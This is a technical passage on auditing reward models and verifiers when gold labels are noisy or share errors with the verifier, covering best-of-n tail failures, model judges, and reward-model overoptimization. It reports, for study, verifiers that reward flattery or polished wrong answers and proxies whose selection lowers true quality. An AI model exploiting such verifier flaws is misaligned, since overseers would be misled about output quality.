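Training data are an obvious source of shared mistakes. A reward model learns from annotators' choices, and the auditor often tests it on choices by the same kind of annotators. Sun and colleagues set out the Bradley-Terry assumption that differences between biases are independent draws centred on zero. A taste that all these annotators share violates that assumption.

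Suppose every annotator gives the longer of two responses a bonus of 0.5 on the reward scale. When the responses are equally good, annotators choose the longer one 62% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will also score the longer response 0.5 higher, so the bonus is part of both e and d. New labels from the same annotators will confirm the model's predictions, and a larger test set will only make the auditor more confident in them.

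A verifier and the gold labels can also share a preference for a certain style or tone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites a study of existing human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. A verifier trained on such choices may reward flattery, and comparing it with labels from similar people would not reveal the error.

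The paper also hypothesises that stressful working conditions may shift annotators' preferences, for instance towards immediate emotional reassurance. If a fraction f of the labels comes from annotators under such stress, and their probability of choosing a given response is higher by δ, the overall probability rises by f·δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model that fits the new probability exactly scores the favoured response 0.12 higher.

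Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not change this shift, or any other tendency that annotators share, whether or not their judgements are correlated. Correlation only makes the shift harder to estimate. In the paper's example, which uses invented numbers, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a within-group correlation of 0.1, provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators. The paper offers a framework and a plan for an audit, but no direct evidence that stress has shifted the preferences in any reward model's training data.

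Related models are a better documented source of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced matches 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did accurate models that had neither in common. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

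Errors in the answer key may account for some of the pattern. If the key is wrong on a question, two models that both give the right answer are counted as agreeing on a mistake, and this will happen more often with accurate models.

The same problem is more serious in another part of the study, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues correlated the models' residuals, the differences between each model's rating and a human rating. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. But both residuals contain the same human error. If two verifiers had independent errors, each with a variance of 0.4, and the label error had a variance of 0.5, their residuals would still have a correlation of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The researchers acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, but without an estimate of the human error, a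 correlation of 0.65 is only weak evidence that the models share mistakes.

### Model judges as gold labels

When an auditor uses a language model to supply the gold labels, any mistake the verifier shares with that model is scored as correct. Kim and colleagues scored models against a judge model's answers instead of the answer key. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, and to underrate more accurate ones.

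Suppose the judge answers 80% of questions correctly and another model answers 60% correctly. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%, and they give the same wrong answer on three fifths of that 15%. The judge marks answers that match its own as correct, so the other model scores 55% + 9% = 64%, above its true accuracy of 60%. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 80%, because the judge would mark it wrong wherever the judge itself was wrong.

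Asking the same judge again does not solve this. Write the judge's score on one run as

G = T + B + w

where B is the judge's stable error on that answer and w changes from run to run. The correlation between two runs counts B as if it were true quality. If Var(T) = 1, Var(B) = 0.4 and Var(w) = 0.1, averaging several runs gives these results:

| Runs averaged | Reliability estimated from repeated runs | True reliability |
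|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.704 |
| 16 | 0.996 | 0.711 |

Repetition removes the random variation but not the bias, so the true reliability cannot exceed 1/1.4, or 0.714. An auditor who relied on the apparent reliability would make almost no correction. The verifier would look worse than it is if its errors were independent of B, and could look much better than it is if it had the same bias as the judge.

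Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a majority vote over 5 or 16 answers from the same judge improved accuracy only modestly. One would expect this if most of a judge's errors recur from run to run.

Using different models helps more, but not as much as their number suggests. The finding that nine judges carry about two effective votes comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli. The nine judges came from seven model families, and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences from each of three datasets that had 100 human labels per item. Kohli treated the majority human label as correct, recorded which items each judge got wrong, and calculated the correlation φ between the errors of every pair of judges. The number of effective votes is

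k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation. On the main dataset φ̄ was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9/4.13, or 2.18, effective votes. At that correlation, no number of similar judges would supply more than 2.6. In the example of a single judge, the errors on two runs have a correlation of 0.8, and nine runs would be worth only 1.2 votes.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same error rates but voted independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the amount of randomness in sampling hardly changed the effective number of independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. In each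 of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies, so choosing one judge per company would not guarantee independence.

Some of this correlation probably comes from the gold labels. When people split almost evenly between two readings of a sentence, judges that choose the slightly less popular reading all count as wrong. But ambiguity is unlikely to be the main cause, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. It had 1.99 on 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two responses. Li and colleagues found wrong labels in RewardBench, and those would also make the judges' errors look correlated.

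*Nine Judges* also tested the Dawid-Skene model, which assumes independent errors. Its accuracy on the main dataset was 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

A more recent test on law gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

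### Reward models that define the truth

Some researchers avoid label error by treating a model's labels as correct by definition. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how true quality changes as a system selects more strongly for a high verifier score. This would have required many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, or *proxies*, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, holding back a tenth for validation. They then selected responses with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

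The gold model can score any output without further labelling, and its scores are correct by definition. Once both scores are on the same scale, any difference between them is therefore the proxy's error. This allowed Gao and colleagues to measure best-of-n with n as high as 60,000 and to test whether the proxy's score was the gold score plus independent noise. If it were, and both the gold score and the noise were normally distributed, a higher proxy score would always predict a higher gold score. Instead, the gold score rose and then fell as selection became stronger, so the proxies' errors did not fit this model.

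What the experiment can't show is how far the proxies' scores depart from human preferences. Call the gold model's score M. The proxy's error relative to people is then

S − T = (S − M) + (M − T)

The experiment measures only S − M. If S − M has a variance of 0.2 and M − T has a variance of 0.5, the variance of the total error, S − T, is 0.7 when the two parts are uncorrelated, but it can be anywhere from 0.07 to 1.33 depending on their covariance. All the models used the GPT-3 architecture, and any mistakes about human preferences that the proxies shared with the gold model would not have appeared in S − M.

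Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and added label noise. In one version they reversed 25% of the training labels, because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. But if annotators make errors independently, a 25% disagreement rate means that each mislabels only about 15% of comparisons.

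Coste and colleagues added noise only to the training data and used the error-free gold model for evaluation, so their results show how proxies trained on noisy labels perform, not what an auditor with noisy labels would find. The label flips they added were also unrelated to any feature of the responses, unlike errors caused by a shared bias toward longer responses.

A modified version could test the corrections for label noise. The researcher would hide the gold scores, give the auditor noisy labels based on them, and check whether the corrected error variance matches the true error variance. Adding a length bonus to both the training and audit labels would show how badly a correction fails when the verifier and the audit labels share an error.

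These two experiments are now mainly of historical interest because their models were small and old by current standards, but the method is still used. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies it by comparing a small model that imitates a large one to a large model that imitates people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also uses it but concedes that model labels are more consistent than human preferences. In one experiment, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead uses the accuracy of final answers as the gold score, so the reference depends less on another model's preferences.

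The study by Raychev and colleagues shows why this dependence matters. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two stories got more Reddit votes. It matched 79% of the votes on held-out stories. The researchers used its verdicts to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some of which reasoned before answering while others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges matched more of the gold model's verdicts on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges supplied the feedback for training story-writing models, the gold model gave higher ratings to the writers trained with verdict-only judges in seven of eight comparisons.

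The gold model was also a verdict-only judge. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that it may have shared preferences with the other verdict-only judges, in which case some of those judges' advantage would reflect shared error. They checked 80 pairs of stories with another judge, which preferred the story from the verdict-only side 42 times. The 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, so the result is consistent with either no advantage or a fairly large one. The second judge was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so even a clear result would not have ruled out a shared preference.

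### Checking for dependence

The simplest check is to measure the verifier against labels from different kinds of sources, such as human raters, an unrelated model and an executable test. If the corrected results differ widely, at least one source probably makes some of the same mistakes as the verifier, or the sources measure different qualities.

With three sources of numerical labels, the auditor can make this more precise. Suppose there are two human raters and a model judge, all on the same scale. Any two of the three are enough to estimate the verifier's error variance with the covariance formulas, so there are three estimates. If all errors are independent, the estimates will agree except for sampling error. In the running example, a covariance of 0.2 between the errors of the verifier and the model judge, or between those of the two human raters, has this effect:

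| Labels used | Only verifier and judge share errors | Only the two human raters share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both human raters | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| First rater and judge | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Second rater and judge | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The true value is 0.40 throughout. The estimates disagree in both columns, and the one from the two human raters is the highest in each. The check can therefore show that some sources share errors, but not which sources do. To identify them, the auditor needs outside evidence, such as a test that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

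Code and problems with checkable answers can provide evidence of whether the verifier and the labels make the same mistakes. The auditor runs a strong test suite, then records where the verifier and the human or model labels disagree with the test results. Suppose that 1,000 programs fail the tests, and that the verifier accepts 300 of them and a model judge accepts 200. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 60 of the same programs. If both accept 150, their errors have a correlation of about 0.49 on these programs. The auditor should repeat the calculation for correct programs.

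The auditor can control for item difficulty with the permutation test from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The test divides the items into groups of similar difficulty and shuffles each judge's errors within each group. This preserves the error rates but removes any other connection between the judges' errors. In 10,000 shuffles the average correlation was 0.06, and none reached the observed 0.391. The paper measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so items that are easy for people but hard for models still contribute to the correlation.

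Faulty tests can distort this check. If a correct program fails them, the verifier and the judge both look wrong for accepting it. Tests are still a useful second source when they err in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a language model checking answers to maths problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, while a rule-based checker accepted none but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. A learned verifier that errs mostly by accepting wrong answers will share far more mistakes with the language model than with the rule-based checker.

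Some checks require no trusted labels. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, start from the eight patterns of verdicts that three classifiers can give. Assuming independent errors, they solve for the share of items that truly belong to each class. In a finite sample, this share must be a ratio of whole numbers, such as 412/1,000. If the solution contains a square root that does not reduce to a whole number or fraction, the errors in the sample cannot be independent.

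The test is too sensitive for most audits because real samples nearly always contain some correlation, if only by chance. The researchers say the result has limited practical use. A more practical version uses four classifiers. The auditor solves the equations for each of the four possible groups of three and compares the estimated accuracies. Large differences indicate dependence. The researchers conjecture that if all four solutions agree fully, the errors are uncorrelated.

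However, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Suppose all four raters judge whether an answer reads well instead of whether it is correct, and otherwise make only independent errors. Each group of three will yield the same solution, but that solution will describe how many answers read well and how accurately each rater detects this. The conjecture therefore needs a further condition to exclude such cases. In the data, a preference shared by the verifier and every source of labels looks the same as true quality, so the auditor can detect it only with a label that does not depend on that preference.

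## Errors among the highest-scored answers

Best-of-n depends more on the highest scores as n grows, so an auditor needs to know how good the highest-scored answers are and how much noisy labels distort estimates of their quality.

### From score rank to expected quality

Let q be an answer's score rank, meaning the share of all possible answers to the same prompt that score lower. If there are no ties, the rank of a randomly sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. All n sampled answers rank below q with probability qⁿ, so the rank of the highest-scored one has the density n·qⁿ⁻¹. Let C(q) be the mean true quality of answers with rank q. The expected quality of the selected answer is then a weighted average of C(q):

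V(n) = ∫₀¹ C(q)·n·qⁿ⁻¹ dq

Gui and colleagues, who credit the identity to earlier work, use it to study how selection changes with n.

One more sample changes the choice only if it beats the current best answer. Its expected benefit is

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ qⁿ(1 − q) dC(q)

The weight qⁿ(1 − q) is the probability that the first n answers rank below q and the next one ranks above it. It is largest at q = n/(n + 1), so the value of a hundredth sample depends mainly on whether quality is rising near the 99th percentile. If C(q) never falls, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows. If C(q) has a single peak, V(n) has at most one peak.

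Suppose a verifier of Python programs works well except at the very top. Up to the 95th percentile, the share of correct programs equals the score rank, so 20% are correct at the 20th percentile and 90% at the 90th. In the top 5% of scores, only 30% are correct. Best-of-n then gives these results:

| n | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected program is correct | 47% | 60% | 68% | 56% | 42% | 32% |

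This verifier ranks a correct program above a wrong one 77% of the time, but when it chooses among n = 32 programs, it does worse than a random pick.

An auditor can estimate the whole curve from one labelled pool. With K answers per prompt, let c_j be the average label of the answers with the j-th lowest score. The estimate for n draws without replacement is the sum over j of

c_j · (j − 1 choose n − 1)/(K choose n)

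At n = K, all the weight falls on the top answer to each prompt, and the pool provides no information about larger n. An auditor who tested the verifier described above only up to n = 4 would see steady improvement. Gui and colleagues prove that for any curve up to K, there is another curve that is almost identical up to K but eventually returns to the quality of a random pick.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the corresponding limit for pass/fail quality. As n grows, the chance of selecting a correct answer approaches the fraction of answers at the very top of the score range that are correct. If the verifier has few distinct scores, the answers at the top are all those that share the highest score. This is why the lenient pass/fail verifier described earlier levelled off at 67%.

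### How the tail of the errors sets the limit

A very high score can come from high quality or from a large error in the answer's favour. The more plausible explanation depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose that half of all answers are wrong (T = 0) and half are correct (T = 1), and that S = T + e. The table gives the chance that an answer with a certain score is correct:

| Distribution of e | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 6 | Score 10 | Limit |
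|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (normal), standard deviation 1 | 82% | 92% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 75% | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones | 67% | 45% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |

If an answer scores 10, the error is 10 if the answer is wrong and 9 if it is correct. Under the Gaussian distribution, an error of 10 is thousands of times less likely than an error of 9, so the answer is almost certainly correct. Under the Laplace distribution, each extra point makes an error about 2.7 times less likely, however large the error already is. Student's t distribution is *heavy-tailed*, which means that extreme values become rare only slowly. Errors of 9 and 10 are then almost equally likely, so the score provides little information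 about quality.

Gui and colleagues prove the same pattern whenever quality has an upper and a lower limit and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, the quality of the best-of-n answer approaches the highest possible quality under Gaussian errors, levels off above the average under Laplace errors, and returns to the average under heavy-tailed errors. Under Gaussian errors, when quality varies continuously, the gap to the maximum shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(log n), so going from 100 samples to 10,000 closes less than a third of it.

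A heavy tail can also go unnoticed for a long time. Gui and colleagues increased n to 512 in simulations with true quality between −1.73 and 1.73. With a t distribution of 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, the best n was 12, and the loss from that peak to n = 512 was 0.495. With a correlation of 0.95, the best n was 32 and the loss was 0.296. A better verifier therefore delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With 30 degrees of freedom, no decline appeared by n = 512, although the theory predicts one eventually.

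Even very rare heavy-tailed errors eventually bring best-of-n back to the average as n grows. Suppose the verifier scores one answer in 10,000 very inaccurately. The chance that a sample contains at least one such answer rises from 0.3% with 32 answers to 63% with 10,000.

The last row of the table shows why tail shape alone is not enough. All the errors are Gaussian, but the scores of wrong answers have more scatter, so wrong answers supply almost all the extreme scores. Best-of-n then approaches the quality level with the largest scatter, which may be far below average. Gui and colleagues simulated six such verifiers, and for four of them the quality of the selected answers had clearly declined by n = 512. In the worst case, it fell 1.94 points from its peak. Since quality could not exceed 1.73, it must have ended below zero, the average for a random pick. This did not happen when scatter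 was equally large for the best and worst answers, because the best answers still supplied more of the extreme scores.

### What label noise does to the curve

The formula for V(n) uses labels only through their average at each score rank. If errors in numerical labels average zero at every rank, the average label at rank q is still C(q), and the estimated best-of-n curve is unbiased. The auditor doesn't need to know how reliable the labels are, although they would need to for a correlation.

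Label noise makes the curve less precise, especially for large n. Suppose an auditor has 500 prompts with 32 answers each, and the label errors have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for n = 1 averages all 16,000 labels, so label noise adds a standard error of only 0.008. The estimate for n = 32 uses one label per prompt, which raises that standard error to 0.045.

Pass/fail labels shift and shrink the curve. If annotators pass a share h₁ of correct answers and h₀ of wrong ones at every rank, the auditor sees

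h₀ + (h₁ − h₀)·C(q)

and V(n) changes in the same way. With h₁ = 0.9 and h₀ = 0.1, a fall of 10 percentage points appears as a fall of 8, but the best n stays the same. An auditor who wants only to choose n can therefore use these labels without correcting them.

This result holds only if the error rates are the same on every prompt. Suppose that moving from n = 4 to n = 32 raises the share of correct selections by 10 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 8 on the rest, for an average gain of 1 point. If h₁ − h₀ is 0.5 on the first half and 0.9 on the second, the apparent changes are +5 and −7.2 points, which average to an apparent loss of 1.1 points.

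Error rates that vary with the score can create a decline or hide one even on a single prompt. In both of these examples, the labels of middle-scored answers are correct:

| | True share correct, middle scores | True share correct, top scores | Label errors at the top | Apparent share correct, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden decline | 80% | 60% | 60% of wrong answers pass | 84% |
| False decline | 80% | 90% | 20% of correct answers fail | 72% |

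The first case can occur when polished wrong answers mislead both the verifier and the annotator. The second can occur when the verifier recognises correct answers in an unusual format but a strict checker rejects them.

One of Gui and colleagues' own experiments may contain a false decline. They had reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model was given both the question and the answer, the share of correct selections showed no clear decline as n, the number of answers to select from, rose to 256. When it was given only the answer, the share peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. This decline largely disappeared when the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual chat format, so the missing question does not fully explain it.

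The correctness labels came from a program that extracted a boxed final answer and compared it with the key. Answers in the top 1% of scores were 8.4 points more likely than the others to contain a box when the reward model was given the question, and 2.6 points less likely when it was given only the answer. Some answers without a box may have been unfinished and wrong, while others may have been correct but in a form the program could not parse. Gui and colleagues did not relabel these answers, so label error could account for part of the decline.

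### Correct answers in the tail of wrong ones

Gui and colleagues suggest using the scores of wrong answers to find out which kind of tail a verifier has. The auditor plots the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each value. Laplace errors eventually produce a straight line, Gaussian errors produce a curve that falls ever more steeply, and heavy-tailed errors produce one that flattens out. This method is much more sensitive to label errors than the best-of-n curve.

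Suppose the scores of wrong answers are normally distributed with mean 0, the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean 2, and both distributions have standard deviation 1. Suppose also that 5% of the answers labelled "wrong" are actually correct.

| Score above | Share of truly wrong answers | Share of answers labelled "wrong" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 19.3% | 1.2 |
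| 2 | 2.28% | 4.66% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.922% | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.117% | 37 |

Above a score of 3, the apparent tail is about 6.8 times too large, because 86% of the answers there labeled "wrong" are correct. The apparent tail also shrinks too slowly as the score rises. With each additional point, the true tail shrinks by a factor of 7, then 17, then 43, as expected for a Gaussian. The apparent tail shrinks by factors of 4.1, 5.1 and 7.9, which is much closer to the constant factor of a Laplace tail.

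The same errors barely affect the best-of-n curve. If the pool has 5,000 answers with each label and all the "correct" labels are right, about 839 answers score above 3. Of these, 99.2% are correct and 94.5% are labeled "correct". The auditor would understate quality by about five percentage points but would still see that the selection is good. Rechecking the roughly 46 answers that score above 3 and are labeled "wrong" would fix most of the error in the tail estimate.

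Accepting wrong answers at random does little harm. If annotators accept 5% of wrong answers regardless of score, the tail of high-scored wrong answers loses a random 5% but keeps its shape. Strict answer checkers are a poor basis for this kind of plot because their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. Lenient unit tests are safer, unless the wrong programs that pass them also tend to get high scores, in which case the real tail is larger than it appears.

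### Tail failures in 65 task and model pairs

Gui and colleagues also looked for tail failures in real reward models. They tested 13 reward models on each of the five tasks in Frick and colleagues' benchmark, using its 32 answers per prompt. For each of the 65 model-task pairs, they calculated the *tail excess*, the share of correct answers among the four with the highest scores minus the share among all 32. A negative value means that the four highest-scored answers include a smaller share of correct answers than the full set.

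Only six pairs had a negative tail excess, all of them on MBPP+, the Python task:

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, points | Best n | Loss from the best n to n = 32, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
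| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

For the last four models, the best policy was not to use the verifier. The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. The tail excess of Eurus-7B was +13.0 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign depending on which model wrote the programs. An auditor who tests a verifier on one model's answers therefore can't assume that the same n is safe for another's.

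The researchers tested whether tail excess is useful in practice by splitting each pair's prompts into two halves. If one half had a negative tail excess, they used it to choose the best limit on n and measured the benefit on the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test. This way, a limit chosen because of chance patterns, including chance label errors, was not tested on the same data.

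A limit on n brought a clear benefit in only 9 of the 130 resulting tests, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. Gui and colleagues measured how well different statistics predicted these cases with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a benefit gets a higher risk value than one without:

| Statistic | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Rank accuracy over all scores | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
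| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The difference between tail excess and rank accuracy is 0.012, with an interval of −0.003 to 0.042, so the study does not show that tail excess predicts better. The verifiers that failed on the highest-scored answers were also poor overall. The advantage of tail excess is that it shows which range of n is at risk. A negative value in the top eighth indicates a risk at n of around 8. The spread of the highest scores did not help, because it does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

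On the six failing pairs, limiting n raised the share of correct selections by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with best-of-32. Choosing at random, but favouring high-ranked answers, raised it by the same amount. Over all 65 pairs, the gains were below one point because most pairs did not need a limit.

Faulty tests could have contributed to the failures on MBPP+. Gui and colleagues take the benchmark's labels as given, but Zhang's audit found that many programs that fail the added MBPP+ tests are not actually wrong. On any one task, label errors that occur at the same rates at every rank could not turn a positive tail excess negative. Label errors could do that only if the tests were stricter for the highest-scored programs than for the rest.

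To fully explain Starling-7B's negative tail excess, label errors would have to lower the pass rate of its top four programs by at least 15.7 points more than that of the whole pool. Eurus-7B would need a difference of only 1.4 points, and its tail excess is slightly positive when the top eight programs are counted instead of the top four. Label errors are therefore a plausible explanation for Eurus-7B, the mildest case, but a much less likely one for Starling-7B, the worst. The other seven reward models did not have a negative tail excess on the same programs, so the faulty tests would also have to affect programs that the six models with a negative tail excess particularly prefer.

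Failed programs with scores in the top eighth were about 13% longer than other failed programs and slightly more likely to run without syntax errors. They also more often contained a description of the function and text outside the code block. A verifier might overrate wrong programs because of such polish, but this explanation is untested, and correct programs that a faulty test rejected would probably look polished too. These differences therefore don't show whether the verifier or the tests were wrong. To find out, experts could judge random samples of high-scored and low-scored failures without seeing the scores, then compare the share of wrong test verdicts in each.

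### Estimating the tail from scores alone

Some researchers avoid label errors by using no gold labels. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors, which would let a language model earn a very high reward without becoming any more useful. They reasoned that if the score is the sum of quality and error, a heavy tail in the errors should appear in the scores.

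Kwa and colleagues had the Starling-7B reward model score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. The scores of 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might have indicated a heavy tail. When the researchers searched for text with the highest possible reward, they found only modest scores on extremely improbable text. They concluded that the reward models they tested were consistent with light-tailed errors.

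The conclusion requires that quality and error don't offset each other, because if they did, both could have heavy tails while their sum has a light one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely. A bigger problem is that light tails guarantee good selection only if errors are independent of quality. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the verifier makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, but no errors otherwise. As the score threshold rises, almost all the answers above it come from this middle range, and their average quality falls back to zero. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall as selection became stronger.

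Starling-7B is a good illustration because it also has the lowest tail excess of the reward models on MBPP+. The two studies used different prompts, so they do not contradict each other. But roughly normal scores on one set of texts did not prevent bad selection on another.

Later methods also use the distribution of scores, though for other purposes. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule to each prompt. They rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 and apply the *Hill estimator*, a standard measure of tail shape, to the gaps between the K highest scores and the maximum of 1:

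κ = (1/K) · Σ log[(1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_(i))]

Here r_(i) is the i-th highest score, and the sum runs over the top K. A larger κ makes the selection more cautious. In tests on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, the method avoided the drop in quality that best-of-n showed at large n, and it reached higher quality than a rule that was always cautious.

Hsu and colleagues call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum, while Kwa and colleagues use the term for errors that are rare but extreme. A heavy tail in one sense is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail in the other. κ also depends on the scale. Squaring each gap doubles κ, even though the answers stay in the same order and best-of-n returns the same one. Hsu and colleagues warn that estimates of κ are imprecise with fewer than 50 samples. They set K to about √n, and under their model the estimate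 has a relative standard error of 1/√K, or about 45% with 32 samples and 18% with 1,024.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, fit a normal distribution to the top scores from a small sample. They use it to predict the highest score in a much larger sample, so that a system can direct more computation to where high scores are likely. Because the method predicts the verifier's score, a correct prediction of a higher score may come with lower true quality if the verifier overrates wrong answers.

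No method based on scores alone can rule out errors among the highest-scored answers. Suppose two verifiers produce the same distribution of scores, but the top answers are correct for one and wrong for the other. Any statistic computed only from the scores will be identical for both. Such statistics are useful for deciding where to look more closely, but the auditor still needs labels to learn whether the top answers are correct.

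### Recovering the error distribution from two labels

With two independent numerical labels per answer, an auditor can in principle recover the whole distribution of the verifier's errors, not just their variance. The method is *deconvolution*, which separates a sum of independent variables into its parts. It relies on a result Kotlarski published in 1967. If G₁ = T + d₁ and G₂ = T + d₂, where T, d₁ and d₂ are independent and d₁ averages zero, then under mild technical conditions the joint distribution of the two labels determines the distributions of T, d₁ and d₂.

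The calculation uses the *characteristic function* φ_X(t), which is the average of exp(itX), where i is the square root of −1. It describes the distribution completely, and for a sum of independent variables it is the product of their characteristic functions. Kotlarski's result gives the one for true quality:

φ_T(t) = exp( ∫₀ᵗ E[i·G₁·exp(iuG₂)] / E[exp(iuG₂)] du )

The error in G₂ contributes the same factor to the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. The error in G₁ disappears because it averages zero. If S = a + bT + e, with a and b already estimated from the two labels, then

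φ_e(t) = φ_S(t) / [exp(ita)·φ_T(bt)]

A standard inversion formula turns φ_e back into the distribution of e.

Dividing by φ_T magnifies the sampling error wherever φ_T is small. In the running example, T has a variance of 1 and b is 1. If T is normal, φ_T(t) is exp(−t²/2), which is 0.14 at t = 2 and 0.011 at t = 3. With 10,000 answers, φ_S has a sampling error of about 0.01. Dividing by φ_T raises this to 0.07 at t = 2 and 0.9 at t = 3, where the true value of φ_e is only 0.17. The auditor therefore has to discard everything beyond about t = 2, which loses the finer detail of the distribution. Getting the same precision at t = 3 as at t = 2 would take about 150 times as many answers.

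The resulting errors in the estimated density matter most in the tails, where the true density is low. If e is normal with a variance of 0.4, its density is 0.63 at the centre and 0.004 two points above the centre. An error of 0.01 is negligible at the centre but more than twice the true value in the tail, where the estimate can also be negative. Deconvolution also assumes that e is independent of T, so it would miss the case where wrong answers have more scatter than correct ones.

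A simpler calculation can show whether large errors tend to be in one direction. After subtracting the averages from the scores and labels, and under the same independence assumptions,

E[e³] = E[S³] − b³·E[G₁²·G₂]

A clearly positive value suggests that the verifier occasionally scores an answer far too high, and best-of-n selects for these errors. This value, too, is sensitive to a few extreme observations. An auditor who only wants to know whether a larger n is safe can average the labels of the highest-scored answers without estimating the error distribution, as long as the label errors average zero among those answers.

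## Choosing which outputs to label and how often

An auditor with money for 3,000 labels can use each one to label a new output or to relabel an output that already has a label. Labeling new outputs reduces sampling error, while relabeling lets the auditor estimate how much of the verifier's apparent error comes from the labels. The better choice depends on whether the auditor wants to rank two verifiers or measure the errors of one.

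### One label per output, or several

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study how to rank two verifiers by accuracy when both make yes-or-no decisions. The auditor can buy several labels for each output and take the majority, or spend the same budget on single labels for several times as many outputs. Dorner and Hardt prove that with a large enough budget, single labels give the best chance of identifying the better verifier.

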